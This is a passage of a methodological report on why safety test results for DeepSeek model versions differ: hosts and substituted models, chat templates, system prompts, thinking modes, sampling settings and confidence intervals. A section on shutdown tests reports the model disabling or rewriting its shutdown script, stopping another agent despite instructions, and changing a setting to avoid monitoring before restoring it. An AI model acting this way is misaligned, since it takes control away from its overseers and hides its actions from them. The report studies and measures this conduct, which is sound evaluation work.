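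### Templates, output limits and hosts' own filters

A host also needs a chat template and a program to run the weights. According to NVIDIA's page for V3.2, DeepSeek changed the template's format for using tools and released the model without a template in Jinja, the language that many serving programs use. Hosts that rely on Jinja have to write their own template, so two hosts could turn the same conversation into different tokens. DeepSeek also added a role for search agents that its official API does not accept, so a downloaded copy can receive input that the official service would reject.

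Hosts also set their own output limits. Google Cloud allows V3.2 at most 65,536 tokens. If a limit cuts off a reasoning trace before the final answer, the grader must judge unfinished text. Kaya stopped answers at 128 tokens in the main experiments, and the AI grader and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of the truncated answers but only 12.9% of the complete ones. Google's limit is 512 times as high, so it should matter only for very long traces. Kaya's figures concern grading, and no one has measured how such limits affect how often a DeepSeek model refuses.

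Filters on outside hosts raise the same problem as DeepSeek's own filter. The Ubicloud study, which the security company Superagent.sh carried out for Ubicloud, handles this well. It names each model's host and does not score prompts that the host blocked. Moonshot's API, for example, blocked three prompts meant for its model Kimi K2.6.

### Testing whether a host serves the published weights

A host's customers can't see the weights, but they can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to the reference copy P and the host Q and collects several answers to each. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

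MMD = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

If P and Q produce answers with the same probabilities, the three averages agree except for chance, and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but an answer from P and one from Q match at only 9. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, before scaling. To check whether chance could produce a value this large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If few of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, the host is probably serving something different.

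In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then applied it in the summer of 2024 to 31 endpoints (each a model as offered by one host) from nine companies, covering four Llama models. Eleven endpoints (35%) deviated from the weights Meta published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

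The 35% is an old result for Llama and doesn't show how many hosts of DeepSeek's models deviate today. The test also can't identify the cause of a deviation or show whether refusals have changed. Gao and colleagues asked the models to continue Wikipedia passages, write code and follow ordinary instructions. A safety tester would need harmful requests and, for DeepSeek, hardware large enough to run the reference weights. Using the official API as the reference is cheaper, but then a filter or a name reassigned to another model could cause the difference.

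A newer audit includes DeepSeek's models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and tested three of them, labeled A, E and H. Their main method was fingerprinting, which sends a model a fixed set of questions and looks for the closest match to its answers in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model, including four of the six sold as DeepSeek:

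| Reseller | Closest match to "DeepSeek-Chat" | Closest match to "DeepSeek-Reasoner" |
|---|---|---|
| A | V3-0324 | deepseek-chat |
| E | deepseek-chat, but a much looser match than the official API | deepseek-reasoner |
| H | Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model | deepseek-chat |

The two wrong matches for DeepSeek-Reasoner may mean only that resellers A and H served the right weights with thinking switched off. The audit chose its models from a November 2025 ranking, when deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner were two modes of one checkpoint. The difference would still matter to a tester, because DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 38.89 points lower on a competition mathematics test through reseller A than through the official API.

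Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested their methods on endpoints whose real models they knew. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the model they advertised and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%, so an endpoint that passes it may still be serving the wrong model.

The effects on safety scores were less consistent. DeepSeek-Chat's harmfulness scores (higher means more harmful answers) were sometimes higher and sometimes lower through the resellers than through the official API, and the differences were smaller than for the other models. Under one attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a researcher who used a reseller would have judged the model considerably safer than it was.

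Developers can also give customers a way to check outside hosts. In 2025, Moonshot published K2 Vendor Verifier, a program that compares how reliably different hosts' copies of Kimi K2 make valid tool calls. It tests capability and does not check refusals.

### CAISI's check and what it can't detect

CAISI avoids most of these problems by not using outside hosts. In its May evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) reports that it ran the model on rented cloud processors at the maximum level of thinking, using DeepSeek's recommended temperature, system prompt, context length and output limit. To rule out configuration errors, it then reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

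CAISI's July assessment covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. CAISI chose the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 over the 16-bit one because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version to its own users. It reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test, partly to check that quantization had not noticeably reduced performance. CAISI tested its own copies of the models and warned that the developers' APIs may give different safeguard results.

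Reproducing a science score is a good way to catch serious mistakes. A badly broken template, a damaged file or an output limit that cut off the reasoning would probably lower it. But a model has little reason to refuse a question about chemistry or physics from an exam, so its score can stay the same while its refusals change. This has happened in several experiments:

- Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B with the original. Accuracy on GPQA fell by only 1.7 points, from 37.3% to 35.7%, but the model went along with requests to deceive 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7%. On a separate set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, a change that chance could explain with 300 requests.
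- When Zhang, Lei and colleagues retrained the R1 series to refuse more, they found no significant decline on GPQA or on tests of mathematics and coding. A host could serve the retrained R1 under the original name and probably pass CAISI's check.
- Reseller E's version of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the equality test on both GPQA and the mathematics questions, and its fingerprint matched the official model. It failed the equality test on both sets of harmful requests.

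This is a limited weakness in CAISI's own work, because CAISI took the weights directly from the developers' releases and used their settings. The check provides much less assurance about an outside host, which may have changed the weights or added a filter.

Kaya's method is a more direct check. The tester gives the reference copy and the host's copy the same harmful requests, along with harmless ones that look suspicious, and counts the disagreements in each direction. In the Llama test, 54 of the 400 prompts got a compliant answer only from the original and 13 only from the 4-bit copy. That difference of 41 prompts is the drop of about 10 points. Disagreements matter only if they lean clearly in one direction, because even Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the grader's label on 3% to 10% of prompts in the stress test while leaving the overall rates almost the same.

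## System prompts, chat templates and thinking modes

Two testers running the same weights without a filter can get different answers because the text around the user's request differs. DeepSeek has changed its advice about that text several times since R1. Since V3.1, testers have also been able to choose whether the model reasons before it answers. These changes arrived with new versions, so their effects can look like changes in safety.

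### How instructions reach the model

The sequence of tokens that a chat template produces has no separate channel for instructions from a developer or host. Its parts simply follow one another, with markers between them. DeepSeek describes the order for V3.1 in its model card, the documentation published with the weights. For the first message in a conversation, it is:

start marker + system prompt + user marker + message + assistant marker + thinking marker

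The model writes everything after the thinking marker, which is a single token. The model writes a reasoning trace before its answer if the marker opens a block of reasoning, and goes straight to the answer if the marker closes one. The system prompt differs from the user's message only in its position and the markers around it, so its influence depends on how the model learned in training to respond to text in that position.

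The template also controls whether the model's earlier reasoning stays in the prompt. V3.1 drops the reasoning from previous turns. V4 does the same by default, but its template keeps all earlier reasoning if the conversation includes tools, such as a search function, according to DeepSeek's V4 encoding guide. The template also inserts a description of those tools into the prompt. Adding a tool therefore changes V4's prompt even if the model never uses the tool, so comparisons of multi-turn jailbreaks should keep the tools the same.

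### DeepSeek's changing advice

DeepSeek's documentation shows the following changes:

| Checkpoint | Advice or format | Consequence for a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | No system prompt; all instructions go in the user's message | A test that uses a system prompt runs R1 outside its recommended setting |
| R1-0528 | Supports a system prompt | The same test now fits the advice |
| V3.1 | Thinking on or off; general tool use only with thinking off | The tester has to choose a mode, and most agent tests run without reasoning |
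| V3.2 | New format for tool calls; can think while using tools | Agent tests can include reasoning |
| V4 preview | Three modes: Non-think, Think High and Think Max | Think Max also changes the prompt |
| V4 Pro 0813 | Effort levels named low, high and max | The tester has to check how the new names relate to the old modes |
| V4.1 Flash | Effort set anywhere from 1 to 100 | V4's modes have no exact counterpart |

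In the model card for *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek said its advice against system prompts also applied to benchmarking. It later changed the card without changing the weights. That edit, *Update README.md*, added a warning that R1 models sometimes skip their reasoning and produce an empty thinking block. To prevent this, DeepSeek recommended making every answer begin with the opening thinking marker. Two testers who followed DeepSeek's advice exactly, one before the edit and one after, could therefore have given the same checkpoint different inputs.

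NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528 Overview* (2025) reproduces the advice for the next version, R1-0528, which supports a system prompt and no longer needs the forced marker. DeepSeek's app and website used a short system prompt in Chinese that stated the model's name, its maker and the date.

The later changes mostly concern thinking and tools. NVIDIA lists thinking with tools among the changes in V3.2. DeepSeek writes in the V4 Pro model card that Think Max uses a special system prompt. The encoding guide includes the text of this prompt, which goes before the tester's system prompt. It instructs the model to reason as thoroughly as possible, write out its entire deliberation and test its logic against "adversarial scenarios". Think High and Think Max therefore differ in their instructions as well as in the amount of reasoning. The instruction to write everything out could also affect the score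 if the grader reads the reasoning trace.

vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model, lists the new names for V4 Pro 0813. AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, a converted copy of V4.1 Flash, includes DeepSeek's description of the 100-point effort scale. V4.1 Flash also accepts system messages mid-conversation, so a tester can add standing instructions after the first user message.

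### Following the advice or fixing the prompt

A tester who follows DeepSeek's advice when comparing the safety of R1 and R1-0528 gives R1 no system prompt and may give R1-0528 the one from the app, so the prompt changes with the version. Giving both models the same system prompt removes that difference but goes against DeepSeek's advice for R1.

CAISI uses the settings that developers recommend, as it did with V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a custom prompt from Z.ai, so a tester who ignored the recommendation would have underestimated the model. Recommended settings are also closer to ordinary use.

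The case against this policy is that developers usually write such advice to improve performance, and a person looking for harmful help has no reason to follow it. A developer can also put some safety measures in the prompt. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a system prompt that the company used alongside safety training to reduce many undesirable behaviors. If DeepSeek recommended a prompt like that for a new version, tests that followed its advice could show an improvement that came entirely from the prompt, which anyone with a downloaded copy of the model could delete.

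The app prompt for R1-0528 contains no safety instructions, so leaving it out of a test doesn't remove any. But the prompt is in Chinese, so including it in an English test would put Chinese text before every request.

Keeping the prompt the same across versions is better for testing whether training made the weights safer. But this applies only to the tester's own text, because DeepSeek trained the versions on different chat templates. For example, V3.1's template for non-thinking mode includes a closing thinking marker that V3's template lacks. If a tester used V3's template with V3.1, a change in refusals might come from the unfamiliar format.

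For a series that starts with R1, it is probably best to test every version without a system prompt and put any necessary instructions in the user's message. This follows the advice for R1, and later models can also run without one. DeepSeek's short example for V4 Pro has no system message. The series would have to leave out Think Max, which adds its own text. A second set of runs with each version's recommended prompt would show whether the trend depends on the prompt. If the two sets disagree, a claim that the model became safer holds only for the prompts that showed the improvement.

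### One checkpoint, several modes

V3.1, V3.2 and V4 can each answer with or without thinking, so each has at least two safety scores. Averaging a model's scores would help only if the tester knew how often people used each mode.

DeepSeek's capability results show how misleading a mismatch can be. These are its scores on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, as percentages of correct answers:

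| | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 59.4 (V3-0324) | 91.4 (R1-0528) |
| V3.1 | 66.3 | 93.1 |

In each column, V3.1 is slightly better than the model it replaced, by 6.9 points without thinking and 1.7 with it. Comparing V3-0324 with V3.1 in thinking mode would show a gain of 33.7 points, while comparing R1-0528 with V3.1 in non-thinking mode would show a loss of 25.1. Both differences come mainly from the change of mode, which makes a difference of 26.8 points for V3.1.

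Turning thinking on can change a model's score much more than then raising it to maximum effort. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, V4 Pro scored 7.7% in Non-think, 34.5% in Think High and 37.7% in Think Max. A test report that gives only the model's name doesn't show whether thinking was on.

The model cards for V3.1 and V4 Pro don't show which mode is safer, because they compare the modes on knowledge, mathematics, coding and agent tasks but not on harmful requests. Reasoning could help a model recognize a disguised harmful request, but it could also help the model produce a more complete harmful answer.

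The comparison between V3 and R1 doesn't settle the question either. Without a filter, R1 was much easier to jailbreak than V3, which doesn't write a reasoning trace. But the two models also had different post-training, so the gap could come from the training, the reasoning, or both.

V3.1 allows a much cleaner experiment, because a tester can send the same harmful requests to the same weights twice and change only the thinking marker. The result would show the effect of thinking on V3.1, though not necessarily on V4. To compare V3.1 with earlier models, the tester should pair its non-thinking score with V3-0324's and its thinking score with R1-0528's, as DeepSeek does in its capability table.

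Agent tests are harder to match across versions because V3.2 can think while it uses tools, whereas V3.1's general tool format works only in non-thinking mode. DeepSeek therefore reported V3.1's results on coding-agent tasks without thinking, although it made a separate format for search agents that think. If an agent built on V3.2 ignores malicious instructions more often than one built on V3.1, the reason could be better safety training or the chance to think before acting. Running V3.2 without thinking as well would help separate the two.

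Hosts' default settings can also confuse comparisons. vLLM's *deepseek_v32*, the code that prepares input for V3.2, leaves thinking off unless the user requests it, while Together AI turns reasoning on by default for V4 Pro 0813. A tester who used both defaults would compare a non-thinking V3.2 with a thinking V4 Pro. Together AI also accepts only two effort levels for V4 Pro, while vLLM lists three, so a tester may not be able to repeat a low-effort result on Together AI.

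### SPLX's three system prompts

A security company's test of V3.1 illustrates how much a system prompt's content might matter. SPLX's *Deepseek-V3.1 AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports more than 3,000 attack scenarios under three conditions: no system prompt, a basic prompt modeled on the security instructions that software companies in finance commonly use, and a "hardened" prompt. An SPLX tool produced the hardened prompt by adding instructions against weaknesses found in earlier tests. SPLX sells this tool, so the article is partly an advertisement for it.

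Higher scores are better in all four categories:

| Category | No system prompt | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 50.42 | 41.07 | 72.60 |
| Safety | 12.26 | 90.35 | 98.53 |
| Hallucination and trustworthiness | Not tested | 7.75 | 100 |
| Business alignment | 1.58 | 57.74 | 84.53 |

The rise in safety from 12.26 to 90.35 doesn't isolate the effect of the basic prompt, because SPLX also changed the attacks. It used a broader set with the prompt than without one, since some attacks make sense only if the model has instructions to break. SPLX attributes the fall in the security score to this broader set, which could also have raised the safety score.

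The comparison between the basic and hardened prompts is probably fairer, since both conditions included a system prompt. With the hardened prompt, safety rose by 8.18 points and security by 31.53. But SPLX designed that prompt around the results of its earlier attacks, so it may work less well against unfamiliar attacks. SPLX also didn't report how often the model refused harmless requests, and a prompt that made it refuse almost everything could also have scored well on safety.

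SPLX describes V3.1's thinking and non-thinking modes but doesn't specify which one it tested, so its results are hard to reproduce and a poor baseline for later versions. They still give a reason to doubt any comparison between a model with no system prompt and one with a company's security instructions.

### Fangcun AI's shutdown tests

Fangcun AI's October 2026 study of V4.1 Flash-1017 gives clearer evidence that an instruction can change a safety result. The group ran 34 evaluations of agents built on the model, testing whether they acted beyond the user's instructions, evaded human oversight or improperly influenced people. According to Reuters, DeepSeek gave Fangcun AI no funding, free computing or special access.

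*DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a hosting company's blog, describes the shutdown test in more detail. The model worked on mathematics questions in a simulated Linux computer, where it could edit the script that would end its session. The explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate at which it disabled the script from 39% to 2% (2.56% in Blanco's more precise figure).

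The instruction alone lowered the rate by 37 points, from 39% to about 2%, which removed about 95% of the cases. Starting from the same 39%, a new version could lower the rate by at most 39 points.

Fangcun AI found that V4.1 Flash-1017 did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including tests of blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. It also did better when explicitly told to allow shutdown, which shows that it follows a clear instruction more reliably. Reuters reports no such improvement when the model was given only the warning, without that instruction, and the researchers warned that the model could still put finishing a job ahead of caution in that situation. A tester would need the earlier models' rates after the same warning alone to find out whether the new version is also more careful without the instruction.

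The model didn't always follow clear instructions. In a long task, it stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Blanco adds that the model changed a setting to avoid monitoring and later restored it. A tester who checked only the final state of the computer would have missed that change.

Fangcun AI's results for V4.1 Flash-1017 may mix two checkpoints. The evaluations began on 4 October, 13 days before DeepSeek released that version. The group had access only to the public API, so its runs before the release must have used other checkpoints. Those runs may have used the V4 models it needed for comparison, but some may have used the launch version of V4.1 Flash and been included in the results for the October update.

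Fangcun AI also cautioned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested. An explicit instruction about shutdown might make the test's purpose more obvious. If so, part of the drop from 39% to 2% could come from recognition of the test, and the instruction might have a smaller effect in ordinary use.

Concordia AI reported the same problem in its November 2026 assessment of V4 Pro 0813, which DeepSeek commissioned. The model often recognized a shutdown benchmark as a test. It rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The guardrails could have been extra instructions, a filter or both.

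The two groups didn't give V4 Pro 0813 and V4.1 Flash-1017 the same task, instructions and guardrails, so comparing these results doesn't measure the effect of the new version. Depending on which figures are compared, the problem appears unchanged (40% to 39%), nearly solved (40% to 2%) or much worse (12% to 39%).

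## Sampling settings, repeated attempts and chance

The same checkpoint, host and prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the host's software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature and top-p settings control this choice. DeepSeek's recommended values have changed since R1, and its API ignores some of the values that testers send.

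### How the software picks a token

The model gives each token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, known as a logit. The software converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(z_V / T)]

Here T is the temperature and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit instead. This is called greedy decoding.

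Top-p removes unlikely tokens by limiting the choice to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A top-p of 1.0 keeps every token.

Suppose that only two tokens can begin an answer. One leads to a refusal and has a logit of 2, and the other leads to a harmful answer and has a logit of 0. The chance of a harmful answer is then:

| Temperature | Top-p 1.0 | Top-p 0.95 |
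|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 0.6 | 3.4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 0% |

At temperature 0.6 the refusal token has a probability of 96.6%, which exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.95, so top-p sampling removes the harmful option. Lowering the temperature can also make a model less safe. If the two logits were swapped, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 would raise the chance of a harmful answer from 88.1% to 99.9%.

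Real answers involve hundreds or thousands of picks, and each one affects those that follow. A reasoning model makes many of these picks before it starts its final answer.

### Refusals that change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025; revised October 2026) measured how often this randomness changes a safety label. The study sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that start the random picks) at each of four temperatures. An AI grader labeled each answer a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label.

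Labels were much less stable at the higher temperature. Across the five seeds, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests changed label at temperature zero, compared with 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. Some of these changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests that changed label over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

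The overall scores changed much less than the individual labels. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found a small effect in the other direction. With 100 answers to each prompt at each temperature, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0.

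A single run can therefore give a fair estimate of an average over hundreds of prompts, because many of the changes cancel out, but it is much less reliable for a single request or a small category. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the label for one answer at temperature 1.0 matched the majority label from five seeds 90.3% of the time. Labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text and hardly changed for self-harm requests, so a test with many copyright requests will vary more between runs than one about self-harm.

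Neither study tested a DeepSeek model. Their results suggest that a change in temperature is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap between two DeepSeek versions, but it could create or hide a gap of two or three points.

### Temperature zero is not fully repeatable

A model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, which many testers choose because they expect the same answer every time. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order can depend on how many requests the host processes together in a batch. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first.

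*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, with greedy decoding, gave one answer when it processed a prompt alone and another when the batch contained eight copies of the prompt. The two answers were identical up to token 58. Batches of 32 and 128 copies produced the same answer as the single prompt.

Reasoning models seem especially sensitive to hardware and batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small distilled model, with 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Across these combinations, the standard deviation of its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics test was up to 9 percentage points at 16-bit precision and almost zero at 32-bit precision. The top tokens in reasoning models often have nearly equal probabilities, so a small numerical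 difference can change which token is chosen, and a long trace gives this more chances to happen.

The effect on refusals appears to be much smaller. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) compared answers from three small models under different batch conditions. Automatic grading found that 0.51% of the safety labels changed. Kadadekar reviewed 63 possible changes by hand and judged only 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a larger set of 15 models, the automatically graded rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

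Kadadekar also reran 55 answers whose labels had changed. With the standard version of vLLM, 22 of the changes recurred, and none did with a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. A tester who runs downloaded weights can use such a setting, but an API customer usually can't control the batch.

Kadadekar's 0.16% and Larsen's 5–12% at temperature zero differ partly because the two studies counted changes differently. Larsen used three labels and five runs, and at least 9 of the 81 changes for one model were grader errors, in which identical answers received different labels. The size of the effect remains uncertain for full-size DeepSeek models.

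### DeepSeek's temperature rules

Greedy decoding causes a more serious problem with R1. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that greedy decoding made models with long outputs repeat themselves more often and caused significant variability across checkpoints. For its capability benchmarks, the company instead used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, typically generated between 4 and 64 answers per question, and reported the average share that were correct. A safety test of R1 at temperature zero may therefore include many answers stuck in a loop, and a comparison with another checkpoint may partly measure which one loops more.

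The recommended settings have moved upwards since then:

| Checkpoint | Setting | Use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Temperature 0.6 (range 0.5–0.7) | General use and benchmarks | *DeepSeek-R1* model card |
| V3-0324 | Temperature 0.3 | DeepSeek's app and website | DeepSeek |
| R1-0528 | Temperature 0.6 | DeepSeek's app and website | DeepSeek |
| V3.2 | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | Downloaded weights | NVIDIA |
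| V4 Pro 0424 | Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 | Downloaded weights | DeepSeek |
| V4 Pro 0813 | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 for agents and 1.0 otherwise | Downloaded weights | DeepSeek |

A tester who follows this advice, as CAISI did with V4 Pro, runs R1 at 0.6 and V4 Pro at 1.0, so any difference between their results could be partly due to temperature. Running V4 Pro at 0.6 as well would show whether temperature matters.

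The official API adds a complication for V3-0324. In that model's card, DeepSeek explains that many users leave the API temperature at its default of 1.0, so the company converts the value before it reaches the model:

- For API values from 0 to 1, model temperature = 0.3 × API temperature.
- For API values above 1 and up to 2, model temperature = API temperature − 0.7.

An API setting of 1.0 thus gives a model temperature of 0.3, while the same setting on a downloaded copy normally gives 1.0. Two reports could both state "V3-0324, temperature 1.0" and describe quite different tests. To match a local run at 0.6, the API user would have to request 1.3. The same conversion may not apply to later checkpoints.

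According to DeepSeek's older documentation, reproduced in Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, the API accepts temperature and top-p settings for the reasoning model deepseek-reasoner without an error but ignores them. A paper that reports testing R1 "at temperature 0" through deepseek-reasoner therefore reports a setting that had no effect.

The same rule on temperature applies to V4 in thinking mode, which is the default. The rules for top-p have changed. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, an English page from before the August 2026 update, top-p had no effect in thinking mode. The newer Chinese page, DeepSeek's *思考模式*, gives separate rules for the two models:

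| API model name | Top-p with thinking | Top-p without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | Ignores the user's value and uses 0.95 with tools enabled, 1.0 otherwise | Uses the user's value |
| deepseek-flash | Uses values from 0.95 to 1.0 and treats anything lower as 0.95 | Always 1.0 |

Giving V4 Pro a tool in thinking mode thus changes its top-p as well as its prompt. The API raises no error, so a tester's records will show the requested values rather than the ones DeepSeek used. Running the downloaded weights avoids this problem.

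### One attempt or many

Randomness also means that a person who receives a refusal can simply ask again. Let p be the chance that one attempt produces a harmful answer. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail to produce one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Small differences in p grow quickly:

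| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 40% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 72% | 99% |

Suppose one group tests an old version once per request and reports that 5% of requests got a harmful answer. Another group tests a new version that has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt, but the group tries each request 25 times and counts the request as a success if any of the answers is harmful. It reports 40%. The new version seems eight times as dangerous, although it is less than half as likely to give a harmful answer on any one attempt.

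Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about the relative safety of AI systems rest on mismatched comparisons of attack success rates. A difference in the number of attempts is one of the easier mismatches to fix. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the number of attempts before the test and reporting both the rate per attempt and the cumulative rate. The rate per attempt is closer to what an ordinary user encounters, while the cumulative rate over many attempts is more relevant to a determined attacker.

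The formula should not be used to convert one published average into the other, because it assumes that every request has the same p. All the following cases have an average of 5% on one attempt:

| Chance of a harmful answer for each request | 1 attempt | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 5% | 72% |
| Spread according to a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 1.9 | 5% | 25% |
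| 50% for one request in ten, zero for the others | 5% | 10% |
| 100% for one request in twenty, zero for the others | 5% | 5% |

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe how the chance of success varies between requests. It estimates the curve's shape from a few attempts and uses it to predict the success rate after many more. This method requires results for each request, because an average of 5% alone is consistent with every row of the table.

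Assuming that every attack has the same success rate can greatly overestimate the effect of repeated attempts. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attacks on agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using malicious instructions hidden in data that the agents read. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. With a shared rate of 57%, the formula would predict 92% after three attempts and nearly 100% after 25. The difference probably arose because some attacks worked almost every time and others almost never.

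Attempts can also depend on one another. At temperature zero, 25 attempts mostly produce the same answer, so the later ones add little. The same happens if the tester reuses a random seed. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewrites the request may do better than the formula predicts, because p rises over the attempts. Trying many different jailbreaks and keeping the best can also raise a score, but it changes the attack as well as the number of attempts.

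Repeated attempts can produce harmful answers even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers made 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests without a special attack prompt. By their approximate manual count, 42% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. They caution that this figure doesn't estimate the chance that a single answer will be harmful. The same figure could result from a very low chance on many requests or a high chance on 21 of them.

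### The margin of error

Even a perfectly run test uses only a sample of the harmful requests that people could make. A 95% confidence interval expresses the resulting uncertainty. If testers repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The usual formula for a measured rate p̂ from N requests is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂ (1 − p̂) / N]

It breaks down at the extremes. If all 50 of 50 attacks succeed, p̂ is 1 and the margin is zero, as if 50 requests had proved that the attack never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. One is the Wilson interval, whose lower end when every attack succeeds is

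N / (N + 1.96²) = 50 / 53.84 = 92.9%

A result of 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 93%, so a drop to 47 out of 50 (94%) in a later version is weak evidence of improvement.

Intervals are wider for rates near 50% and for smaller samples. If 10 of 50 requests get harmful answers, the rate is 20% and the Wilson interval is 11% to 33%. With 80 of 400, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to 16% to 24%. To halve the margin, a tester needs about four times as many requests.

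DeepSeek's own comparison of V3 and R1 is large enough to show a difference. On direct requests without the filter, R1's unsafe rate was 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error of 3.4 points if each of the 1,120 requests produced one independent answer. But half of the requests are translations of the other half, and a model may well treat a question and its translation alike. In the worst case, the test has only 560 independent questions and the margin grows to 4.8 points, still smaller than the gap. With the filter on, the gap is 3.2 points and the worst-case margin is 3.0, so the gap is only just larger than chance could explain.

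These margins cover only chance, not the effect of a different filter, host or grader.

### Comparing versions prompt by prompt

When testers give two versions the same requests, they can reduce the uncertainty by comparing the two answers to each request. Some requests are harder than others for any model to refuse, and a paired comparison removes this variation.

Suppose an old and a new version answer the same 100 requests, with these results:

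| | New version harmful | New version safe |
|---|---|---|
| Old version harmful | 9 | 9 |
| Old version safe | 1 | 81 |

The old version gave 18 harmful answers and the new one gave 10. If these are treated as two separate samples, the 8-point difference is within the margin of error of about 9.6 points, so the result is inconclusive. But the versions behaved differently on only 10 requests, and the new one was safer on 9 of them. If the versions were equally safe, each of those requests would be equally likely to favor either one.

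McNemar's test uses exactly these disagreements. Let b be the number of requests on which only the old version was harmful, and c the number on which only the new one was. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which applies the test to programming problems, gives the statistic as

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (9 − 1)² / (9 + 1) = 6.4

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With so few disagreements, the exact version of the test is more reliable because it calculates the coin-toss probability directly. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses this version. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1, in either direction, is 22/1,024, or about 2%, so the new model version seems safer on requests like these.

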